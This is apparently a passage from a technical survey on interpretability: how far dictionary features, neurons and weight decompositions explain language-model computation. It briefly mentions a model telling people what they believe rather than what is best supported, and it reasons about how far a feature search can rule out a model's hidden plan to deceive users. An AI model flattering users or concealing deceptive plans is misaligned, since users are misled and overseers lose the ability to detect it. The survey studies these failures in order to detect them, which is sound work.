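1. They estimated each dictionary feature's effect on the classifier as m(text with the feature set to zero) − m(text), where m is the classifier's output. If switching off a feature for "she" lowers the score for "nurse" from 0.9 to 0.6, its effect is −0.3.
2. A person inspected the features with the largest effects and judged which had nothing to do with the profession.
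3. They set those features, 55 in all, to zero.
4. Optionally, they trained the classifier a little more on the same biased data with the features still switched off.

The test used biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. The original classifier was 63% accurate. Removing the features raised accuracy to 88.5%, and the extra training raised it to 93%, the same as a classifier trained on unbiased data.

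A person choosing among named features achieved this result, but *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* later matched it with a much simpler method. An ordinary probe was 93.7% accurate when trained on the biased data with pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" deleted. The comparison depends on which layer the probe uses. At the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, deleting the words gave 86.5%.

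The same post reports that most of SHIFT's benefit came from features for individual words. Switching off only the 10 features at the model's input, before any layer had processed the text, gave 85.6% accuracy. So the experiment doesn't show that people can remove a more abstract concept, such as flattery, which no list of words would capture.

Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still thinks that it is sometimes impossible to collect data that separates the right pattern from the wrong one, and that a person who can recognise the wrong pattern inside the model can then correct it in a way that ordinary training can't. For example, a model might learn to give the answer people believe instead of the answer best supported by what it has learned, and the two will match in any data that people have labelled.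 A sceptical commenter wondered how often this would happen in practice, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data. The method also depends on a person judging features correctly from their descriptions and examples, which can be misleading.

### Naming the elements afterwards

Dictionary features can also serve as the elements of a concept bottleneck model. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) built one by finding the features first and naming them afterwards. They used CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as vectors in the same space, so a picture of a sleeping cat lies close to the words describing it.

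They first trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for a large collection of pictures, without labels. They then compared each dictionary direction with CLIP's vectors for the 20,000 most common English words, and named the feature after the closest word:

name of feature c = the word v that maximises cos(d_c, T(v))

Here d_c is the feature's direction and T(v) is CLIP's vector for the word. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to recognise objects or scenes from the feature strengths, with a penalty that kept most of its weights near zero. In one example, the classifier predicted "ball pit" from strong features named "colorful", "spheres" and "fence". They reused the features for four image datasets and report that the resulting classifiers perform well.

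People who looked at the pictures that most activated each feature found the features more coherent than CLIP's own neurons. Features were less coherent, and their names less accurate, when the closest word was a weaker match. One weakness of the naming step is that it always assigns a word, even if none of the 20,000 fits.

A wrong name would not reduce the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier uses the feature's strength and not its name, but it would mislead anyone reading the explanation. Leakage in ordinary bottleneck models has a similar effect, although their training at least pushes each score towards its named concept. Dictionary features are named only after they are fixed, so nothing pushes them towards their names. Their advantage is that each feature is something the network already represents, so the network does not have to learn a concept such as "furry" from unreliable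 labels.

### Features as a way to discover things

Dictionary features have had their best results so far in applications that look for concepts the user doesn't already have. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that this explains the mixed record. In probing and steering, the user supplies the concept, and many other methods work well. There are far fewer alternatives when the user wants a list of candidate concepts.

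One of their examples is about what makes people click on news headlines. A researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on vectors that represent whole headlines, selects the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several others, including asking a language model directly, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. The same group of researchers made the argument and produced the evidence, so independent tests would be valuable.

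Their other main example is Anthropic's work on how Claude produces its answers, which used a type of transcoder. After Claude wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the next line, which ended with "rabbit". Experiments that altered the features confirmed that Claude was planning the rhyme. The work also found features that few people would have thought to train a probe for. When Claude added 36 and 59, one active feature stood for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50, and another stood for a sum ending in 5.

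Unreliable features matter less in this kind of work because the researcher can check the result. If a "protest" feature misses half the headlines about protests, the researcher can still count those headlines directly to see whether they attract more readers, but a monitor that relies on the same feature will miss half the protest headlines.

However, simpler methods can also discover things. Kantamneni and colleagues had a dataset for telling human writing from a chatbot's, and a punctuation feature led them to notice that the chatbot's texts more often ended with a full stop. They later found this flaw in the dataset again by running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most. In their post, Kantamneni and Engels say that the features made such flaws much easier to find, and that the ordinary method might miss a pattern that was only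 the second or third most important. Marks reports that plain searches of the training data were also a good substitute for dictionary features in an exercise where teams searched for a model's hidden objective.

*Position*, the conference version of the argument, is slightly more cautious. It drops the advice against using sparse autoencoders on known concepts from its title, and says in its abstract only that they "may be less effective" there. Marks puts less weight on discovery than Peng and colleagues do. He estimates that finding unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the value of interpretability, and thinks most of the rest comes from cases like SHIFT, where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it.

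## How much of a network's computation do the features capture?

Researchers can tolerate gaps in a dictionary of features if they use it only to generate hypotheses. Gaps matter more when the goal is to explain how a network arrives at its answers, because the explanation will omit any computation that runs through what the dictionary misses. Dictionaries miss a substantial amount, and the most common way of measuring that amount can make it look far smaller than it is.

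### Measuring the reconstruction error

The common measure compares activations with the dictionary's reconstructions of them. If x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average activation, the fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where E stands for an average over many tokens. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always returned the average activation would score 1. Researchers often report 1 − FVU instead, which they call the variance explained.

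The other common measure is how much the network's loss rises when the reconstructions replace the original activations. Researchers often turn this rise into a percentage by comparing it with the rise from a drastic change, such as setting the activations to zero. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstructions and 10 with zeros. The dictionary then recovers (10 − 2.2)/(10 − 2.0), or 97.5%, of the lost performance. This percentage is high mainly because setting the activations to zero makes the network useless. The loss with the reconstructions is still a tenth higher than normal, which would make a language model noticeably worse.

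Replacing a network's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction of them can seriously damage the output, even when the dictionary explains nearly all the variance. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is either 10 or −10, and no later layer uses it. The second is 0.5 if the subject of the sentence is plural and −0.5 if it is singular. A dictionary that reconstructs the first number perfectly and drops the second leaves only about 0.25% of the variance unexplained (0.25/100.25), but the network can no longer choose between "is" and "are".

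It is less clear whether real reconstruction errors are unusually harmful for their size. Wes Gurnee found that they raised the loss more than random changes of the same size, as Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) recount in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. The gap disappeared in later experiments that instead changed each activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. So the errors seem to do about as much harm as other realistic changes, and networks are probably insensitive to changes in most random directions.

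### The error that larger dictionaries leave

If a dictionary's error comes only from missing features, a larger dictionary should fix it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark looked for error that missing features don't explain, using public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They reasoned that a missing feature leaves an error equal to its direction multiplied by its strength. A linear formula can usually estimate that strength from the activation, so it can usually predict this kind of error. They fitted the best linear formula for predicting the error from the activation and called the remainder the nonlinear error.

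In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger dictionaries had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant when the number of active features was also roughly constant. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. Both kinds of error raised the network's loss about in proportion to their size.

Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error doesn't consist of features that a larger dictionary would capture. When they trained new autoencoders on each kind of error, the one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are modest. A stronger clue is that a slower but better method of choosing feature strengths cut the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, which suggests that a poor encoder isn't the main cause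 of the nonlinear error. Allowing more active features reduced the nonlinear error, but Gao and colleagues had found that this makes features harder to describe.

The newest figures come from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), which found something close to the two-number example in real language models. A few tokens, often including the first in a text, have very large values in a few coordinates, which draw the network's attention to those tokens. As a result, a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models studied. If that direction's share of the variance is w and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, the usual score understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about 1/(1 − w).

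For Qwen 2.5 7B, the factor was about 890. The dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models, they missed 12–33% of the variance outside that direction. Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which lowered the remaining error by 34% for Qwen but by less than 5% for the other models.

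These dictionaries had only four features per dimension, so larger ones might miss less. The distortion is negligible in several public dictionaries that rescale activations or leave out extreme ones, but in *Gemma Scope 2* the typical error outside the dominant direction is about twice the overall error.

### Circles and curves

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction at all. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar dictionary directions and found a group that places the days of the week in order around a circle. If Monday is day 0, day n lies at

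(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at about (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate. A different direction might give every day its own value, but it would put some days from opposite sides of the circle close together, so both coordinates are needed to preserve the order of the week.

Under their definition, a group of directions counts as a multi-dimensional feature only if it can't be split into simpler features. Latitude and longitude would be two ordinary features if they varied independently, and dog breeds would be many ordinary features if no two occurred together. A circle can't be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values.

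To test whether networks use the circle, the researchers gave them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of 49 right, so having the circle doesn't show that a network can calculate with it.

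Even a network that can do such sums may not do them by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. This is compatible with the earlier experiment if the circle supplies the day or month as input to a calculation with ordinary numbers.

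The points between the days may also mean nothing. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the weekday circle in even steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction associated with early and late times changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states. A dictionary with one feature per day could represent these states reasonably well, although it would not show how the days are arranged. But weekdays are already separate, so the result may not carry over to continuous quantities such as colour or length.

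In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how a model represents the number of characters so far in a line of text, which is closer to a continuous quantity. Claude 3.5 Haiku can work out where to break lines in a document with a fixed line width, even though it receives tokens rather than letters. The researchers averaged its activations at each character count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation.

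Ten dictionary features cover this curve in overlapping stretches, with one active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. Together they reconstruct the curve closely, so little information is missing, but no single feature represents the count. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax". The added complexity can be greater elsewhere. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that autoencoders often cover some parts of a curve several times and split others more finely than necessary. A dictionary can therefore have a low reconstruction error even when its features are hard for a person to piece together.

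### Tracing a line break

To find out what a feature does, researchers often ablate it, which means switching it off. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, they change the activation x to

x − fᵢdᵢ

and let the rest of the network run. This leaves the reconstruction error in place, so any change in the output comes from removing the feature.

Ablating features one at a time shows little about how they work together. An attribution graph maps which features influence which others on a particular prompt. Each arrow estimates how much one active feature adds to another, usually from the rate at which the later feature's value changes with the earlier feature's strength.

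Gurnee and colleagues made such a graph for a text whose lines have at most 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but a space and that word would bring the line to 51, so Claude should start a new line. (With atomic number 50 the word would be "tin", which fits.)

In the graph, features for the lengths of individual tokens feed into features for the current position and for the width of the previous line. These two groups activate features for the number of characters remaining. Those features and the features for the planned word, "aluminum", together activate features that predict a new line. To check this, the researchers replaced the activation's usual value for 42 characters with its average for other counts, and this changed whether Claude broke the line.

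The graph was useful for discovery. The researchers had first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that Claude doesn't represent cleanly. But the graph showed only the stages of the calculation. To learn how Claude compares the position with the width, they had to study its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when the line is nearly full.

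This was also a favourable case, since even tiny language models learn to break lines. In the broader 2025 study that found the planned "rabbit" rhyme, Anthropic's researchers wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Attribution graphs also contain error terms, which represent the part of the network's activations that the features don't reconstruct. A graph can show what an error term influences but not what produced it, so causes can't be traced back past that point. The error term might contain one missing feature, a piece of a curve, or a large part of the mechanism.

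### Do features cause what they correlate with?

Features tied to a single word are the simplest to test, because it is clear what ablating them should do. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated such features in seven pairings of a language model and a set of dictionaries. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, this lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than ablating other features of similar strength did.

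These are averages, and a feature can have an effect without being necessary. In the dictionaries for two Llama-based models, 96–98% of the ablations at most about doubled the word's rank number among the candidates for that position, compared with 62–71% for the Gemma 2 models. Other features in the Llama-based models apparently carried the same information. Cho and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how the dictionaries were trained, but the language models also differed, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

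In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) started from a feature's direction instead of the text that activates it. They calculated which words the direction should promote and picked features whose words belonged together, such as "ice", "frozen" and "freezer". Ablating one of these features affected its main word more than ablating a matched control did in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 dictionaries qualified, though the share depends on the threshold. The rest may have effects that a test of single words can't detect, such as directing attention.

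Most researchers look for features that correlate with a behaviour. Correlation is a less direct guide to what the network uses, because the network may not use a feature that merely rises and falls with one it does use. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove more broadly that if an intervention pushes activations in a direction in which the data didn't vary, correlations can't in general determine even whether the output will rise or fall.

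Guo and colleagues also tested how well two methods predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output of four language models. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation, were right in 91–97% of cases, and a linear probe in only 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and the probe read only the last token, so it missed any feature that was active only earlier in the prompt. Gradients became unreliable for most features when the researchers steered at five times a feature's maximum strength, and the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times.

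Good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary's features are useful either. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared 15 dictionaries for steering a network that analyses images of the sky. Thirteen did worse than a direction obtained by simple subtraction, and the dictionaries' reconstruction errors didn't predict which two would do better.

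Ablation can mislead when the dictionary represents an activation with features that partly cancel. Suppose the activation is (6, 0) and the dictionary rebuilds it from the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 5, so that the second coordinates cancel. Ablating the first feature leaves (3, −4), but the −4 was never in the network's activation. The damage from that −4 would make the feature look important.

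Delisle and Tan found this along the dominant direction. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that did the most damage when ablated had no match in a dictionary trained from another random seed, although about half of all features had one. In the four models they checked, removing only the parts of the top features outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage. Leaving out the few features aligned with the dominant direction, at most 4% of the total, made the list of most damaging features much more repeatable.

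### How stable are attribution graphs?

An ordinary attribution graph covers only the features that are active before an intervention. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested what happens when the set of active features changes, using small Pythia models and mostly top-k dictionaries. In the public dictionaries, ablating one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, features that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change.

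Li measured each graph's prediction error, with 0 for a perfect match with the real change and 1 for predicting no change. The ordinary graph's typical error was 0.74, while a version that updated all the readings and then selected the top k again had an error of 0.12. The problem is much smaller with ReLU dictionaries, where a feature's strength rises gradually from zero instead of jumping. Graphs built from dictionaries with different random seeds also matched poorly when each kept only its own active features, and much of what they lost involved features just below the cutoff.

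However, the ordinary graph better predicted how an ablation would change the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the activation than actually occurred. A graph can therefore give a fair estimate of the features' combined effect even when it is unreliable about individual features.

### Evidence of presence and of absence

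An incomplete set of features can still show that a network uses a particular piece of information. Gurnee and colleagues found that changing the character count also changed the line break. This is good evidence that Claude uses the count, even though their dictionary of features was incomplete.

Showing that something is absent is much harder than showing that it is present. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model represents a plan to deceive its users, and a 70% chance that a search of the dictionary would find the plan if it existed. Suppose also that the search never gives false alarms. If it finds nothing, the probability of a plan falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.9), or about 3%. If the search had only a 10% chance of finding the plan, the probability would still be about 9%.

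Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Variance explained can't show which it is, because rarely active concepts contribute almost nothing to the total variance, and dictionaries are most likely to lack these concepts. A search for features would also miss any tendency that the network doesn't represent explicitly. If the search does find a suspicious feature and ablating it changes nothing, the network may still use the same information, because other features can carry it too.

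## What units have been proposed instead, and do they do better?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders only imitate parts of a network, so they can leave things out or add things that aren't in the network. Researchers can avoid this by studying parts the network already has. In 2025 and 2026, several groups went back to studying neurons, and another began dividing up the weights. Meanwhile, two large laboratories moved much of their effort away from breaking networks into parts. Even with neurons and weights, people still have to work out what each piece does and put it into words.

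### How a gated neuron works

Most current language models use gated neurons, which take two readings of the incoming activation x instead of one. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives the neuron's output as

a = σ(g) × u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

The function σ is smooth and similar to ReLU: its output is close to zero when g is well below zero and close to g when g is large. With SiLU, a common version, g = 4 and u = 3 give an activation of about 11.8, and g = 4 and u = −3 give about −11.8. If g is −4, the gate is almost closed, so u = 3 gives only about −0.2.

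The neuron then adds a × w_down to the residual stream, where w_down is a fixed vector, so it always writes along the same line, in a direction set by the sign of a. Because the two signs can mean different things, researchers often treat a neuron as two units, called poles. When the gate is wide open, a is roughly g × u, which equals ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]. The positive pole is therefore strong when g + u is large, and the negative pole when g − u is large. Like a transcoder feature, each pole reads one direction and writes one direction, but it requires no separate training.

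### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons could replace dictionary features in circuits. They used sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" and not "is". For each kind of sentence they looked for a small set of neurons that could do the job while every other neuron stayed at its average activation. If m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, then

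faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m normally − m with nothing working)

Suppose m is normally 5, falls to 1 when every neuron is held at its average, and is 4.8 when only the circuit runs normally. Faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. The researchers also held the circuit at its average while the rest of the network ran normally, to check that nothing else could do the same job.

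In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, so neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of dictionary features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, whereas the dictionary circuits sometimes had to include an error term.

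Arora and colleagues then studied how a model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An automatic search found 257 important neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. On 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could usually switch the answer from the capital to the state.

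These experiments are good evidence that the chosen neurons matter. But these 23 neurons make up only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How much transcoders add

Neuron circuits and transcoder circuits agree partly because many transcoder features closely match single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* calls a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both closely match those of one neuron. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, neuron features made up 37% of the dictionary but 83% of feature activations.

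Neuron features were also the most faithful part of the dictionary. The study compared how small changes to an MLP's input affect the MLP's output and the transcoder's output. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other features together.

Retraining transcoders from another random seed gave a more mixed result. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, and 78% of those were neuron features, meaning copies of single neurons. In the largest transcoder, which had a million features, 22,000 recurred, but only 48% of those were neuron features. The study does not establish what the other recurring features were.

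Transcoders also represent some things that single neurons don't. The researchers looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in the text that activated it most, compared with close to zero for neurons. Gemma 3 4B also seemed to have no dedicated neuron for "red" in the layer they examined. It used three neurons that each had other meanings, and transcoder features combined two to four neurons into something that responded cleanly to red. The researchers aren't sure how much the model itself uses these combinations.

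### Does each neuron have one job?

Neurons in language models used to seem uninterpretable. When Bricken and colleagues rated their interpretability in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14. But Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata attributes much of the apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to others derived from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated patterns.

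This kind of explanation could make almost any pair of meanings look related, since one can usually think of a chain between them. Watching a neuron during training is a better test, because the intermediate steps should appear in the right order. But even if the neuron's history is well documented, a person who knows it as an "iy" detector will still be surprised when it responds to "do it yourself".

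The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as a single concept. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figure as a rough guide.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, and larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret simply because there were too few of them, they should have stayed that way in a network of the same size. This counts against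 superposition as the explanation for that layer, though it doesn't rule out superposition in other networks.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. The researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A neuron's strong activations therefore seem to account for most of its effect on the model's predictions.

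They also grouped each neuron's strong activations by the neurons that cause them and the later neurons that use them, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This is better than checking whether the activating passages look alike, because passages that look unrelated can still serve the same step in a computation.

AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a description alone, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token dataset. When the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

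The 73% is the most informative of these results because it tests whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the rest of the network depends on. The 95% is less impressive because the comparison passages were random text. A description such as "Colorado" would easily pass that test even if the neuron did not respond to half of all passages about Colorado, or also responded to passages about Utah. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

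### Judging neurons by what they write

Shone and Dunlap focused on what neurons add to the residual stream. They read this with the J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how a small change in each input number affects each output number. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text, giving one linear map per layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Researchers use the map to read a vector in the middle of the network as words the model is inclined to output.

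One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. Its automatic description, which was based on what activates it, doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. These findings answer some of the old objections to neurons, but they don't make neurons good detectors. A neuron that is equally active on password cracking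 and on the Gospels can't be used to detect password cracking, however consistent its output is.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. They chose neurons by the passages that activated them most, their descriptions and their J-lens readings, without using labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

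This is a useful result for a method that needs no extra training. It also resembles the results for dictionary features, which lost to ordinary probes at detecting known concepts. The neurons did better at steering, where the features in *AxBench* scored poorly, but the two studies used different tests.

### Larger models and unfamiliar text

The result about the strongest 7.8% of activations came from one model, so inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In every family of models that weren't mixture-of-experts, larger models needed more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total.

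| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Describing every neuron the largest Gemma model needs to predict one token, at ten words each, would take nearly three million words. The circuits of about 200 neurons are much smaller because they had to preserve only the choice between two verb forms, while the rest of the network could stay at its average. A complete account of a prediction evidently also gets longer as the model grows.

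Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched their model's "shared expert", which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together was more efficient and needed 12%. The neurons are still sparse by that measure, but less so than in the original result.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look selective partly because the router has already sorted the text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's grouping. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

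The blogger testingthewaters, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), praises the work on neurons but points out that people originally wanted interpretability to help them explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Ordinary text may contain few such situations. A sample of it can also miss a neuron's rarer modes, such as the tornado mode that Tigges and colleagues report in a "Colorado" neuron. Researchers had already found that the sentences that most strongly activated a BERT neuron changed from one collection of text to another, and even with better tools for describing neurons, they still need to look at the right text.

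### Crowding in the residual stream

Even if every neuron had only one meaning, the network could still have superposition elsewhere. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a small language model with four layers of 3,072 neurons, or 12,288 in all. These neurons all write to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so many of their output vectors must overlap.

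*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this makes weights hard to interpret. The direct connection between two units, called a virtual weight, depends on how much the direction one unit writes overlaps with the direction the other reads. Suppose a unit for chemistry writes (1, 0) and a later unit for Arabic reads (0.6, 0.8). The virtual weight is 0.6, which could mean that chemistry is evidence of Arabic, or only that the two units had to share space. If the units are never active on the same text, the connection has no effect.

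In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights between dictionary features went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues still regard neurons as polysemantic, but the problem they describe would remain even if neurons were not, because a person could describe every neuron accurately and still misread the connections between them.

Superposition among neurons is also possible in principle. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a theoretical construction that fits 64 small circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, with one circuit active at a time. If real networks do much of this, the right unit would be a circuit that uses parts of many neurons, and researchers who looked at neurons one by one would miss it.

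### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in a network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version in January 2025. It was designed to write all of a network's weights as a sum of components, only a few of which would matter for any one input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components needed a hundred times the memory. The method also relied on gradient-based estimates of which components mattered, and these estimates are sometimes wrong.

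*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025) replaced the full-sized components with much smaller subcomponents, which researchers can group into larger components afterwards. It tested which subcomponents mattered by weakening random combinations of them. The newest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), came from the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2026 and is the first to handle a complete language model.

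Each subcomponent reads one direction v and writes one direction u. For an input x, it contributes u multiplied by v · x. Suppose a weight matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). We can split it into a subcomponent that reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 1), and another that reads (0, 1) and writes (1, −1). On the input (3, 0), the first contributes (3, 3) and the second contributes nothing, so removing the second would not change the result. On (0, 3), the first contributes nothing and could be removed instead.

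There are many ways to split a matrix, and VPD chooses one as follows:

1. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents, u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, plus a small remainder.
2. A separate network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, as a number g from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential).
3. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1, and runs the network with the altered weights. An essential subcomponent stays at full strength, while an unnecessary one can take any strength from zero to full.
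4. It picks some values of m at random, and searches for others that damage the output as much as possible. Training penalises any change in the network's predictions.
5. Training also penalises large values of g and subcomponents that are necessary too often. This keeps the number in use low and discourages one subcomponent from doing several jobs.

Step 3 is meant to prevent the kind of splitting found in sparse autoencoders. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 for both cats and dogs. A false decomposition could split this 2 into a "cat" part of 2, a "dog" part of 2 and a remainder of −2. For a picture of a cat, only the cat part would count as necessary, and that part alone gives the right answer. But an unnecessary part should do no harm when left on, and leaving the dog part on gives 2 + 2 = 4, so training penalises this decomposition.

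### What VPD found

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to their four-layer model, which has 67 million weights. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 were ever much use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. When they made half, twice or four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed at about 6,500–7,000 by a slightly different count, while transcoders kept adding features as their size increased. This is good evidence that VPD avoids the splitting that makes dictionary size hard to choose.

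The researchers tested how much the subcomponents capture by measuring the model's loss with different ones switched on. They also worked out how much of its original training the model had needed to reach the same loss.

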